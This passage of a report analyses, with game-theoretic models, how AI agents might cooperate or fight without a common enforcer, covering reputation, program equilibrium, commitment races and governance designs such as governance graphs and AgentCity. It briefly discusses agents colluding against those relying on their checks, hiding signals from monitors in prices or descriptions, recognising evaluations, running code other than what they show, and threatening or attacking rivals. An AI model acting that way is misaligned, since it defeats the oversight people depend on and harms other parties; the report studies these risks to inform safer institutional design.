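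Suppose each defection has a probability m of becoming known to everyone, after which nobody cooperates with the culprit again. If it stays secret, nobody reacts. Defecting still gains 1 now, but the expected later losses shrink to mδ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting only when δ is at least 1/(1 + m). The last column of the table gives the smallest expected number of rounds that meets this condition, if δ reflects only the chance of another round.

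| Chance that a defection becomes known (m) | Lowest δ at which cooperating pays | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 |

Even poor detection can be enough to keep the peace if agents expect to keep dealing with others for a long time. Vanderschraaf proves a more general version of this condition for communities whose members change partners and can refuse to deal with anyone they distrust. His agents cooperate with the innocent and boycott the guilty, including anyone who deals with a guilty agent. Under this rule, if agents have any constant chance of making a mistake, everyone eventually boycotts everyone else. More forgiving rules avoid this problem, but agents must then know when each offence happened as well as who committed it.

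All of this assumes that the news is public. Vanderschraaf tested whether gossip could have the same effect by adapting a simulation by Gaylord and D'Andria, in which agents wander a grid of 2,500 cells and trade with those they meet. Half of the agents are honest and keep a blacklist of cheats, which they exchange with their trading partners. The other half are cheats. In the original version, the cheats always cheat and their blacklists are truthful, and the honest agents end up far ahead.

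Vanderschraaf made the cheats slightly cleverer. They cheated only a third of the time, and they added their victims to their own blacklists so that other honest agents would shun the victims without hearing their side. These cheats did better than the honest agents throughout the 500 rounds. When he ran the simulation for 1,000 rounds and cheats were only a quarter of the population, the honest agents eventually overtook them. When cheats were three-quarters of the population, the honest agents lost more than they earned.

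Nobody changes strategy in these simple simulations, so the exact proportions mean little. They do expose a real weakness, though, since AI agents can write convincing false reports with almost no effort. Vanderschraaf concludes that reputation needs some public and reliable source of information, and that a body which only publishes records might be enough, without the power to use force. Such a body would need less power than Hobbes's sovereign. But if every agent depends on the same records, whoever keeps them has considerable power to punish, because they can ruin an agent by listing it as a cheat.

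### New names and copies

An AI agent can escape a bad record more easily than a person can. Its owner can register it under a new name, restart it with its memory wiped, or run many copies and use only a few to cheat.

Changing names undermines cooperation more than hiding a defection that might later be discovered. Suppose everybody hears about a defection, but each later partner has only a probability r of recognising the culprit under its new name. The culprit has nothing more to lose, so it defects every time, getting 1 from partners that recognise it and 3 from those that do not. Cooperating is better only if δ is at least 1/(2r). If r is one half or less, no discount factor is high enough for the prospect of future dealings to deter defection.

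Other agents could protect themselves by judging all copies of a model together, but then each owner has little reason to protect the shared reputation. Suppose 1,000 copies have different owners, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being caught cheating in any round. Even if one owner's copy never cheats, the chance that none of the other 999 is caught in a given round is only about 37%. This has the same effect as cutting δ to 0.37 or lower, so each owner may as well cheat before another copy ruins the model's reputation.

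One proposed remedy is to give each agent a persistent identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, with attached information that others can check before dealing with it. Because an owner can always start another instance, the identifier would deter cheating only if it were tied to something the cheater can't easily replace, such as the owner's identity or a deposit.

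The deposit only has to be slightly larger than what an agent can gain from a single betrayal. If a new identity costs F, an agent that cheats and then buys a new one in the next round gains 1 and pays δF, so cheating is unprofitable once F exceeds 1/δ. A deposit of this size is easy to arrange for small purchases but hard for an agent that might one day control a large account. Somebody also has to issue the identities and make sure that nobody gets a second one for free.

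### Attacks that leave no one to retaliate

A victim must also survive to retaliate. The Foole has this in mind when he asks about a crime so profitable that it puts a man beyond "the power of other men". His example is seizing a kingdom. Among AI agents, the equivalent would be an attack that deletes a rival or permanently takes over its accounts.

Suppose an agent can start a fight, which lowers its payoff by c and which it wins with probability w. The winner gets 3 a round forever and the loser gets 0. Attacking is worth 3w/(1 − δ) − c on average, and continued peace is worth 2/(1 − δ), so attacking is better when 3w − 2 > c(1 − δ).

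If w is two-thirds or less, attacking is never worthwhile. But if w is 0.75 and c is 1, it is worthwhile whenever δ is above 0.75. Patience therefore favours war here, unlike in the ordinary repeated game. The agent bears the losses from the fight once and keeps the gains for ever, so the more it cares about the future, the less those losses matter.

Permanent retaliation can make such attacks more likely. An agent with even odds of winning would not attack a cooperative partner, because a 50% chance of getting 3 per round is worth less than a certain 2. But if retaliation has left both agents with only 1 per round, and c is 1, either does better by attacking when δ is above 1/2.

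Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, reach the same conclusion with a richer model. Two parties contest a resource in each of two periods. They can arm and then divide it peacefully, or they can fight, which eliminates the loser and leaves the winner with whatever the war has not destroyed. Peace avoids the destruction, but both sides have to keep arming because neither can commit to not arming in the second period. After a war, the winner no longer has to arm. When weapons are at their most effective, parties that value the second period as much as the first prefer war if it destroys less than a fifth of the resource. If they value the second period half as much, they prefer war only if it destroys less than a seventh.

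The parties fight even though each knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it is, so distrust plays no part. A common enforcer that could hold both sides to a disarmament agreement would remove the reason for war. This argument for an enforcer differs from the one about frightened modest agents, and repeated dealings strengthen it rather than weaken it.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their weapons, but only up to what Fearon calls the "war constraint". He describes a feedback loop in which arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable. The condition above can illustrate the problem. Suppose both agents give up 0.3 a round to maintain defences that reduce an attacker's chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.6. If these defences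 took nothing from their payoffs, nobody would attack, since 0.6 times 3 is 1.8, which is less than the 2 they get from peace. But the defences lower the value of peace to 1.7, and a winner could stop maintaining them, so an agent with a δ above 0.9 would still attack.

How often this would happen among AI agents depends partly on what a victory is worth. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* points out that two sides can trade if they settle peacefully but not if they go to war. An agent that needs its rival's services may get less than 3 a round after destroying that rival. With w at 0.75, an attack can be worthwhile only if the winner gets more than 2.67 a round. Agents that do different work and buy from each other are therefore safer than agents that compete for the same customers.

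Witnesses matter even more. Hobbes told the Foole that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that success would teach others to overthrow him in the same way. In a population of many agents, there is a simpler reason not to attack: an attack eliminates only its victim, and the attacker's other partners can stop cooperating. At w = 0.75, the attacker expects to gain less than 0.25 a round, but a victorious attacker loses 1 a round for each other partner that hears of the attack and stops cooperating, so one such partner is enough to make the attack a mistake. Elimination is therefore most tempting when an agent has only one important rival, when nobody can tell who attacked, or when victory would make the attacker too strong to need anyone else.

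## Agents that can read and bind one another need no ruler

Retaliation comes only after a betrayal, so it cannot protect an agent that the betrayal destroys or one that never learns who attacked it. An agent would be safer if it could know beforehand what its partner would do. In Hobbes's state of nature, whoever carries out their side of an agreement first has only the other party's word to go on, and nothing forces the other party to keep it.

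In software, the tie between promise and action can be much tighter, since a program's text determines what the program does. An agent could show others the code that will make its decision. It could also bind itself in advance to act in a stated way, using a commitment device that others can check. Agents that can do both might keep their covenants without a sovereign to punish those who break them.

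### What visibility achieves

In Schaefer and Sohn's model, trust unravels because no agent can see its partner's α, which measures how much the partner minds inequality. If α is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, no pairs keep the peace while it is hidden, but about 69% could if it were visible. Peace requires both partners to have an α of at least 1/3, which five-sixths of agents do, and 5/6 × 5/6 is about 69%. In another 28% of pairs, a conditional cooperator meets an unconditional defector, and in the last 3% both agents are unconditional defectors.

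Seeing each other's α makes even more difference when unconditional defectors are rare. If the lowest α is 0.32 instead of 0.2, 96% of pairs can cooperate when they see each other's α, but there are still none that can cooperate when they don't see it.

Agents would also have a reason to let others inspect them. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owner of a good car would welcome a mechanic's inspection, and buyers would then think worse of any owner who refused one. The most modest agents likewise gain by showing their α. This makes the rest look worse and gives the next most modest a reason to show theirs, so openness could spread through a population much as distrust does.

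But an agent that can see its partner's preferences may still not know what its partner will do. Two conditional cooperators who know each other's α are still in an assurance game, and each will attack if it expects the other to. The 31% of pairs that include an unconditional defector fight anyway. Yet even an unconditional defector prefers mutual cooperation (a payoff of 2) to mutual defection (a payoff of 1). It defects because its choice has no effect on its partner's. If its partner's cooperation depended on its own, it would cooperate, and so would a dominator.

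### A program that cooperates with its copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a way to create this dependence. Two owners face a prisoner's dilemma once, and each submits a program to a shared computer to choose an action for them. In Tennenholtz's example, they are deciding whether to open their disk space to public use. Each program can read the other's text before it acts, because a program is a file as well as a set of instructions. Both owners submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

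The table compares this copy-checker with two simpler programs, using the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

| | B: copy-checker | B: always defect | B: always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: copy-checker | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A: always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A: always cooperate | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If B submits the copy-checker, A gets 2 by submitting it too. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching, so the pair of copy-checkers is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. This equilibrium doesn't require the players to meet again or punish each other afterwards.

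It also needs hardly any trust. In the one-round assurance game, A had to think B more likely than not to cooperate. Here the copy-checker does at least as well as "always defect" in every column, so A loses nothing by submitting it, whatever it expects of B. Neither side has to perform first. (Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but either owner can leave it at no cost.)

The copy-checker's weakness is that it defects against any program whose code differs from its own. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an irrelevant comment in one program's code is enough to make both defect. They would also defect if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of copy-checkers to "an all-out war between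 incompatible cliques". If ten versions were equally common, only one pair in ten would cooperate. Owners could give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance and add every new program to it.

### Cooperation by proof

A program could avoid this problem by judging its opponent on what the opponent does rather than on how its code is written. One such program, which Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as FairBot's rules of proof never prove anything false, no opponent can exploit it.

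Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this result is much less obvious. Each needs proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, which looks like Hobbes's problem. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that when they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, about 95% guessed that both would defect.

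Two FairBots cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", the system can also prove P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the short derivation. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this conditional from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, and both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

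Critch and colleagues explain this result, which can look like a trick, using a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both agents cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agents can check that proof, which gives them a proof that S has one. Together with S itself, this proves that both agents cooperate.
2. The agents would find this second proof and cooperate.
3. So if S has a proof, both agents cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so the first two steps are a proof of S.
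4. Since S has a proof, both agents cooperate.

Real programs cannot search forever, so Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots still cooperate if both their length limits are high enough, even when the limits differ.

A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect seems friendlier than FairBot and never exploits anyone, but two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate". In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a computer-checked proof to settle what happens when one of them meets FairBot. FairBot defects and the friendlier program cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and the other gets 0. FairBot's rule is conditional in the same way as Hobbes's second law of nature. Among agents that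 can read each other's code, this cautious rule is both safer and more peaceful.

Barasz and colleagues fault FairBot for cooperating with programs that would have cooperated anyway. Their PrudentBot adds a second condition for cooperating, which is that it must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. That could be harmful in a mixed population where some agents cannot read code, because in Baliga and Sjöström's model unconditional cooperators stop fear from spreading.

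### Cooperation by simulation

An agent could simulate its opponent instead of looking for a proof. The obvious version cooperates if the simulated opponent cooperates, but it never finishes when it plays against itself, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple fix. With a small probability, ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response.

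When two of these programs meet, one of the simulated copies eventually cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it in the chain copies that cooperation. If ε is 0.05, this takes 19 simulations on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.1, but would get 2 by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat, though here the earlier rounds are simulated and only the last is actually played.

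Because the program sometimes cooperates blindly, it averages 0.95 instead of 1 against an opponent that always defects. If a lone cooperator lost 98 instead of getting 0, the same ε would cut the average to about −4. Lowering ε to 0.001 nearly removes this loss but raises the average number of simulations to 999.

Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 49), Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will". This is easy to prove against a simulating program that copies whatever it does. Owners would therefore not all have to choose the same method, whereas with copy-checkers they would.

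Simulation is harder in larger groups. A program that simulates two others starts almost two new simulations on average, and each of those starts almost two more, so the total can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by letting all the programs read the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. Any outcome can then be an equilibrium if it leaves every player better off than the worst the others could force on it. The paper also proves that without shared random numbers, simulating programs cannot reach every outcome that copy-checkers can.

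### What agents can bind themselves to

Conditional programs can support many agreements besides equal cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for them, like the one for repeated games, but it applies even if the players never meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma, it covers any outcome that players can reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each gets at least the 1 it could get from mutual defection. For instance, A could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if B always cooperates, and always defects if B does anything else. B would average 1.2 and A 2.4. B does better by accepting than by refusing, so this is also an equilibrium.

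In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai and three colleagues proved a similar theorem for commitment devices in general, including contracts between people or companies. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. A seller who cuts its price then wins no customers from the others, so all of them do best to charge what a monopolist would. The sellers avoid a price war, but their customers pay more. Duclaux and colleagues similarly worry that AI agents assigned to check on one another could use the transparency that lets them cooperate to collude against the people who rely on the checks.

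### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Tennenholtz assumes that the shared computer runs exactly the programs it receives. Without that guarantee, an agent could show a copy-checker but run "always defect". Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, players who choose programs without randomizing can sustain only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

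Checks don't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a check exposes a false program with probability v, and both sides then defect. The cheat gets 3 if it goes undetected and 1 if it is caught, an average of 3 − 2v. An honest agent gets 2, so an agent gains nothing by cheating if v is at least 50%. If a successful betrayal were worth 100 instead of 3, v would have to be at least about 99%.

Honest agents must also be willing to risk cooperating. Impostors that pass the check have the same effect as hidden dominators, so if a betrayed agent loses 98, one undetected impostor in a hundred is enough to bring back the war that open code was supposed to prevent.

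Some processors can sign a fingerprint of the program they are running, which lets a distant agent check that the program matches the code it has seen. The agents then depend on the processor's maker, as Tennenholtz's players depend on whoever operates the shared computer. The maker needs much less power than Hobbes's sovereign, because it never has to punish anyone. But it must be honest, because if it signed even one false fingerprint for a friend, that friend could betray everyone who trusted the signature.

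A deeper problem is that checking a program binds only the program, not its owner. Someone whose agent has proved that it will never attack can start a second agent that will. For payments, a good solution is to let the checked program hold the money so that the owner cannot withdraw it, as smart contracts (programs on a shared ledger) do. Attacks have no equally good solution, because the owner can launch them from any machine they control. Open code is therefore a better substitute for Hobbes's sovereign in enforcing covenants than in protecting against violence.

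### Whether anyone can read a neural network

Cooper and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Oesterheld has the same doubt about most real programs. In the AXRP interview, he treats the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons for their beliefs about each other.

An agent can simulate another by running its network without understanding it, but the copy needs the same instructions, memory and input as the real agent, and it must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent that has passed a fixed set of tests can still do anything on inputs outside the set. Tests deter betrayal only if the agent cannot tell them from real encounters, and the researchers note that AI systems that recognise evaluations raise the same concern.

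A more practical reply is to keep the network out of the binding decision. A network could negotiate the terms while a short program that anyone can read decides whether to release the payment. Owners would have a reason to build agents like this if many of their partners were FairBots. As Critch and colleagues observe, FairBots cooperate only with opponents whose cooperation they can verify, so an agent whose code is too tangled to verify loses the deal even if it would have kept its side.

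Agents may also be able to cooperate with only partial knowledge of one another. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that see only how similar they are to their opponent. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a program receives a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. It cooperates if the programs it would trust have a high enough combined probability, so an opponent it has misjudged can exploit it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether transparency has these effects in general, because new information changes how programs behave as well as what they can detect.

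### Whether inspection helps an attacker

An agent that reveals its code to prove its honesty to a partner may also show an attacker how to break into it. In the earlier model of attacks that eliminate the victim, a patient agent attacks if its chance of winning is 75% but not if it is 60%. If reading a rival's code raised its chance from 60% to 75%, the agent would start a war that it would have avoided had the code been secret.

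Firms already keep code secret for competitive reasons. Oesterheld notes in the AXRP interview that stock-trading programs deal with each other constantly, but their owners hide how they work because trading is close to a zero-sum game. When one side's gain is the other's loss, transparency can't lead to cooperation that benefits both.

When agents have something to gain from a deal, they can limit what they reveal. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to agents with private information, using programs that set conditions on disclosure as well as on action. An agent could then withhold its information from any partner whose program did not commit to suitable behaviour in return. Another option is an inspector that reads all of an agent's code and reports only whether the agent will keep a particular agreement. The short payment program is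 safer still, because it exposes nothing about the network behind it. These remedies are again better suited to making deals than to preventing attacks, because an agent would have to open nearly all of its code to inspection to prove that it will never attack anyone.

### Races to commit

Conditional programs can support unequal agreements, so each agent would like to set the terms. Suppose each owner can submit either a demanding program, like the one that cooperates only 60% of the time, or an accommodating program that accepts such a demand and otherwise cooperates on equal terms.

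| | B accommodates | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| A accommodates | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| A demands | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken. If neither side knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each makes a demand with probability two-thirds. Both then make demands in 44% of meetings, which end in mutual defection even though the agents could read and bind each other perfectly.

If one agent can commit visibly before the other, it gets 2.4. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it has learned much about its partner, and the two may bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met. Writers on cooperation between AI agents call this a commitment race. It resembles what Hobbes called anticipation, except that the agents rush to make threats rather than to attack. The threats could be much worse than a refusal to cooperate. For example, an agent might bind itself to delete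 a rival's data unless the rival pays.

One defence is a policy of refusing all such demands. In the example, refusal lowers the refuser's payoff only from 1.2 to 1, but it lowers the demanding agent's from 2.4 to 1. An agent that knows its partner will refuse therefore does better to offer equal terms. Oesterheld compares a state's rule against negotiating with terrorists to a line in its source code. The other side has to see the rule before it commits, so an owner should build the rule into an agent from the start.

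Refusal is riskier when the agents honestly disagree about what is fair, because each may see the other's terms as a demand. Oesterheld suggests continuing to cooperate, but only as much as leaves the other side with nothing to gain from its demand. If the partner cooperates 60% of the time, the agent can cooperate slightly less than 80% of the time. The partner then gets just under the 2 it would get from equal cooperation, and the agent gets about 1.4, which is more than it would get by refusing. This works only if the partner's program accepts less than it asked for. If the partner has already bound itself to accept nothing less, both get 1.

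## Enforcement can be shared or built into the environment

Even agents that can read one another's code may need somebody to punish attackers, because commitment devices protect deals better than they prevent attacks. Hobbes gave this job to a sovereign. Many agents could share the job instead, or designers could build rules into the markets and networks that agents use, so that breaking those rules is impossible or leaves an agent worse off.

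### A right to punish that everyone holds

John Locke described enforcement without a ruler in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). In his state of nature, a moral law forbids people to harm one another, and everyone has the right to punish those who break it, so a thief has to fear bystanders as well as the victim. Locke thought people could live in peace this way, though not securely. They favour themselves when they judge their own disputes, they disagree about what the moral law requires, and they have no common judge.

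Hun Chung, who modelled Hobbes's modest agents and dominators in 2015, argues in *Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit* (2022) that these three problems are not enough to guarantee even occasional war. War also requires some gap in what people know, and he examines two such gaps.

One gap is disagreement about probabilities. Suppose agents A and B dispute 10 units, and a fight would cost each of them 1. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 5 from fighting and B expects 3, so they can find a division that both prefer. But if each thinks its own chance is 70%, each expects 6, and no division of 10 gives both of them that much. (The numbers are not Chung's.)

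The other gap is uncertainty about whether bystanders care enough about the moral law to use force to uphold it. Even a bystander who would certainly step in does not deter a cheat who believes they won't.

Chung concludes that there is a role for an "ultra-ultra-minimal state" that only solves these problems of knowledge. For AI agents, it might be a service that publishes reliable records of who did what and who has committed to respond. Vanderschraaf's work on gossip suggested a similar body.

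Even with better records, agents could disagree about what counts as an offence. *Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature* (Barrett, 2019) draws on experiments with public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. It argues that people need government to keep the peace among those who disagree about morality, rather than to restrain the wicked or the selfish. Two AI agents might agree that one copied the other's price list but disagree about whether that was theft. If the owner of the list punishes the copier, the copier sees an unprovoked attack and may punish the owner in return. Shared enforcement therefore requires agreement on which acts are offences as well as on the facts.

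Shared punishment can work very well when people make the rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom ran experiments in which groups drew on a common resource. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that her groups achieved 37% of the possible gains when they could not communicate, and 97% to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and sanction one another. People also complied more with rules they had made than with identical rules imposed on them. In a later replication with language-model agents, covenants backed by sanctions produced full efficiency but communication alone failed, much as Hobbes would have expected. But no participant in these experiments could destroy a rival, so the results are better evidence about keeping covenants than about preventing attacks.

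### Several guards instead of one

If the danger is attack, somebody has to hold enough force to stop it. Hobbes thought that several holders of force would fight each other. *Designing Political Order* (Abramson, Awad and Kenkel, 2025) tests this idea with a formal model of competition under anarchy. In the model, whenever a monopoly of force can produce peace, an order in which several agents keep coercive power can too. Such orders also generally need less investment in coercion than a monopoly does.

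A simple example, made up for this report, shows how guards can deter one another from attacking. Three equally strong guards protect a marketplace and split fees of 6 a round equally. In any fight, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force, and the winners split all the fees. A guard that attacks the other two wins 6 one time in three, an average of 2. Two guards that gang up on the third win 3 each two times in three, again an average of 2. Each guard already gets 2 in peace, so any cost of fighting makes attacking worse than peace.

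This balance depends on the guards being equally strong. If their strengths are 2, 2 and 1 but they still share the fees equally, the two stronger guards can attack the weakest and win four times in five, for an average of 2.4 each. Dividing the fees in proportion to strength would restore peace, but it would also give every guard a reason to arm. *Political Order* (2015) similarly finds that cooperation without any authority is feasible if people are roughly equal in wealth and fighting ability, though it describes their lives as poor and short even then.

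Abramson and colleagues show which orders are possible, but like the folk theorem, their result does not show that agents will reach a good one. They also explain that a wasteful monopoly might last because any single agent does best as a monopolist that invests more in coercion than peace requires. An enforcement service for AI agents would likewise have a reason to drive out its competitors.

*What Kind of Order Out of Anarchy?* is more pessimistic about protection run as a business. It finds that self-governing groups are best for the population but have trouble surviving, and that the usual outcome is competing lords. Their competition uses up everything that collective protection saves, and people can end up worse off than with no state at all. This can happen even when a peaceful order with several guards is possible, because lords who compete for profit have no reason to choose the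 order that uses the fewest resources. Having several guards is therefore not enough, and somebody also has to decide how they are paid and what they may do.

### Setting what an offence costs

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a design of this kind for AI agents in *Institutional AI*. They worry that training cannot guarantee an agent's goals, and that agents that behave well alone may still collude when they interact. They would therefore leave the agents' goals as they are and change what the agents can do and what they lose by doing it.

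If an action brings an agent a payoff u, the institution subtracts a sanction S when the action breaks a rule. If S is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule while the others comply, no agent gains by breaking it alone. The institution has three parts:

- A public manifest lists the forbidden actions and the consequences, in a form that machines can read.
- A component called the Oracle looks for violations in action logs and messages.
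- A component called the Controller applies the penalty by moving the offender to a different standing, such as "warned", "fined" or "suspended". Each standing can remove some of the agent's abilities.

They call the map of standings, and of the events that move an agent between them, a governance graph. One advantage is that checking it doesn't take more work as the number of possible relationships grows. A population of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs, and inspectors would have to examine every pair to know how each would behave. With a governance graph, inspectors check the rules once and then monitor the 1,000 agents.

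Pierucci and colleagues want compliance to be every agent's dominant strategy, but their mathematical condition guarantees only that it is the best response when everyone else complies. In the assurance game, complying is already the best response to compliance without any sanction, and frightened agents may still attack. The sanction in that game has to exceed 1 to make cooperation the better choice whatever the others do. The condition also covers only agents that break the rules alone. A sanction of 2 deters an agent that can gain 1 by itself, but not a pair that can gain 3 each by colluding, and collusion is one of the dangers the design is meant to address.

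A sanction also cannot take more than the agent has to lose. An agent that earns 2 a round and has a discount factor of 0.9 values all its later rounds at 18. If the worst penalty is permanent exclusion, the agent will not be deterred from a theft worth 20, even if the Oracle catches every thief. A deposit that the agent forfeits when caught could make up the difference.

The shape of the graph matters because the Oracle will make mistakes. Suppose one agent in 100 breaks the rules every round, and the Oracle flags 90% of offenders and 5% of innocent agents. If the Controller suspends every agent on its first flag, about five of every six suspended agents are innocent. If the first flag brings only a warning and the Controller suspends agents flagged twice in a row, about three-quarters of the suspended agents are guilty, as long as the mistakes are independent. But the warning lets every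 offender break the rules once without being suspended. Pierucci and colleagues accept that some settings need immediate suspension because delay would allow irreversible harm. An attack that destroys its victim is such a case, so the institution would punish the largest number of innocent agents when policing the offences that matter most to Hobbes.

Pierucci and colleagues have tested governance graphs in one setting, a simulated market where firms choose how much to produce and can raise prices by jointly producing less. They plan further work on the spread of fake news and on credit markets. The case for using governance graphs to prevent attacks is still theoretical.

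### Law that runs as software

A governance graph needs somebody with the authority to run it. But AI agents on the open internet belong to many owners, and no owner can impose rules on the others. Ruan and Zhang designed AgentCity for this situation, building it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. They divide power three ways. Agents debate and vote on rules for particular tasks, and these rules become smart contracts. Software carries out the work within those contracts, and humans judge disputes and punish offenders.

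The system checks work before payment. The software that does a task must first record its work on the ledger, so that nobody can invent a record afterwards. A component called the Guardian then scores the work for signs of abnormality, and a further check compares it with evidence of progress. If something looks wrong, the Guardian can freeze the task without waiting for a human. Agents with poor records lose reputation and win fewer tasks, and they also have money at stake. Each agent is registered to a human owner, who bears the sanctions the human judges impose.

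Ruan and Zhang argue that this last link makes the whole population behave well, because owners who pay for their agents' offences will control them, so if most owners are reasonable, most agents will be too. However, a well-behaved majority doesn't always bring peace. A few dominators can frighten all the modest agents into attacking if being betrayed would do them enough harm. The checks before payment may matter more than owners' good sense, because they limit how much an honest agent can lose to a dishonest one.

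Ruan and Zhang preregistered an experiment to test whether agents that answer to separate owners will cooperate, and whether the system still works as the population grows. In it, 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited resource and produce goods together. Their paper lists the results as pending, so AgentCity is still a detailed proposal and not yet evidence that shared enforcement works.

### What the enforcer cannot see

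Software can punish only what it can detect. AgentCity's ledger shows which services agents have connected and on what terms, but not what happens inside each service. It could show that an agent hired a translation service, but not that the service secretly copied the documents. Ruan and Zhang say that detecting what happens inside a service would require processors that can certify which programs they are running. Pierucci and colleagues point out that agents can also hide signals to each other in prices, timing or product descriptions that look innocent to a monitor.

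Designers can avoid part of the problem by making some offences impossible. A payment service that releases money only when the goods arrive does not depend on the buyer's honesty. A suspended agent without access to a market cannot place an order there, however much it would gain. This is an advantage over Hobbes's sovereign, who mostly has to frighten people out of crimes they are able to commit.

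The advantage of building enforcement into the environment doesn't extend beyond that environment, because an agent can attack a rival's server from outside the market where they both trade. The market could confiscate the attacker's deposit, but only if someone truthfully reported who the attacker was. Contracts cannot establish the attacker's identity, so enforcement again depends on Chung's minimal state or on courts.

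### Who writes the rules

Critics can object that these designs only hide the sovereign. In AgentCity, humans write the foundational contracts, which no agent can change. Agents decide what work to do, but humans set the minimum deposits, the formula for reputation and the threshold for freezing a task. The clerk agents that come with the system hold another kind of power. One of them turns the voters' decisions into working code, so a mistranslation could become law. Ruan and Zhang leave elections for clerks, and an analysis of what hostile clerks could do, to future work.

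In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that making the sovereign subject to the laws sets a judge over him with power to punish him, which creates a new sovereign. The second sovereign would then need a third to punish it, and so on without end.

The argument assumes that every guard needs another guard above it. In AgentCity the three branches check one another in a circle, so the chain of guards need not be endless. The rules are also public, and the people who wrote them cannot secretly make an exception. The objection does show that both designs contain a common enforcer, at least for the agents inside them, but not that this enforcer needs the undivided and unlimited power that Hobbes demanded. However, the circular checks work only if the branches are willing to act against each other, which no contract can ensure.

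### Punishers who hold back or join together

Those who punish often bear a loss, and everyone benefits from the punishment whether or not they helped. Suppose a witness loses 1 by punishing an offender, and each witness gains 4 if at least one of them punishes. If they cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each punishes with the same probability.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness punishes | Chance that nobody does |
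|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

A thief may therefore be safer in front of a crowd than in front of two people, which is a problem for Locke's proposal in a large population. Agents could solve it by deciding in advance which of them has to act. They could also pay the punisher from the offender's deposit, but a reward of more than 1 gives every agent a reason to make accusations, including false ones. Automatic penalties avoid the problem because software like the Controller or the Guardian applies them without deciding whether acting is worthwhile.

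Collusion is harder to prevent. If three guards decide by majority and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independent of the others, the chance of a corrupt majority is 2.8%. With five guards, it falls to about 0.9%. These figures no longer hold if the guards share a weakness. If all five run on the same AI model and the same trick works on each of them, the chance of a corrupt majority is 10%, the same as with a single guard. Designers who want to share enforcement among AI agents therefore need guards with different models and different owners, and no one company should supply most of them.

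## AI agents may not be in Hobbes's situation

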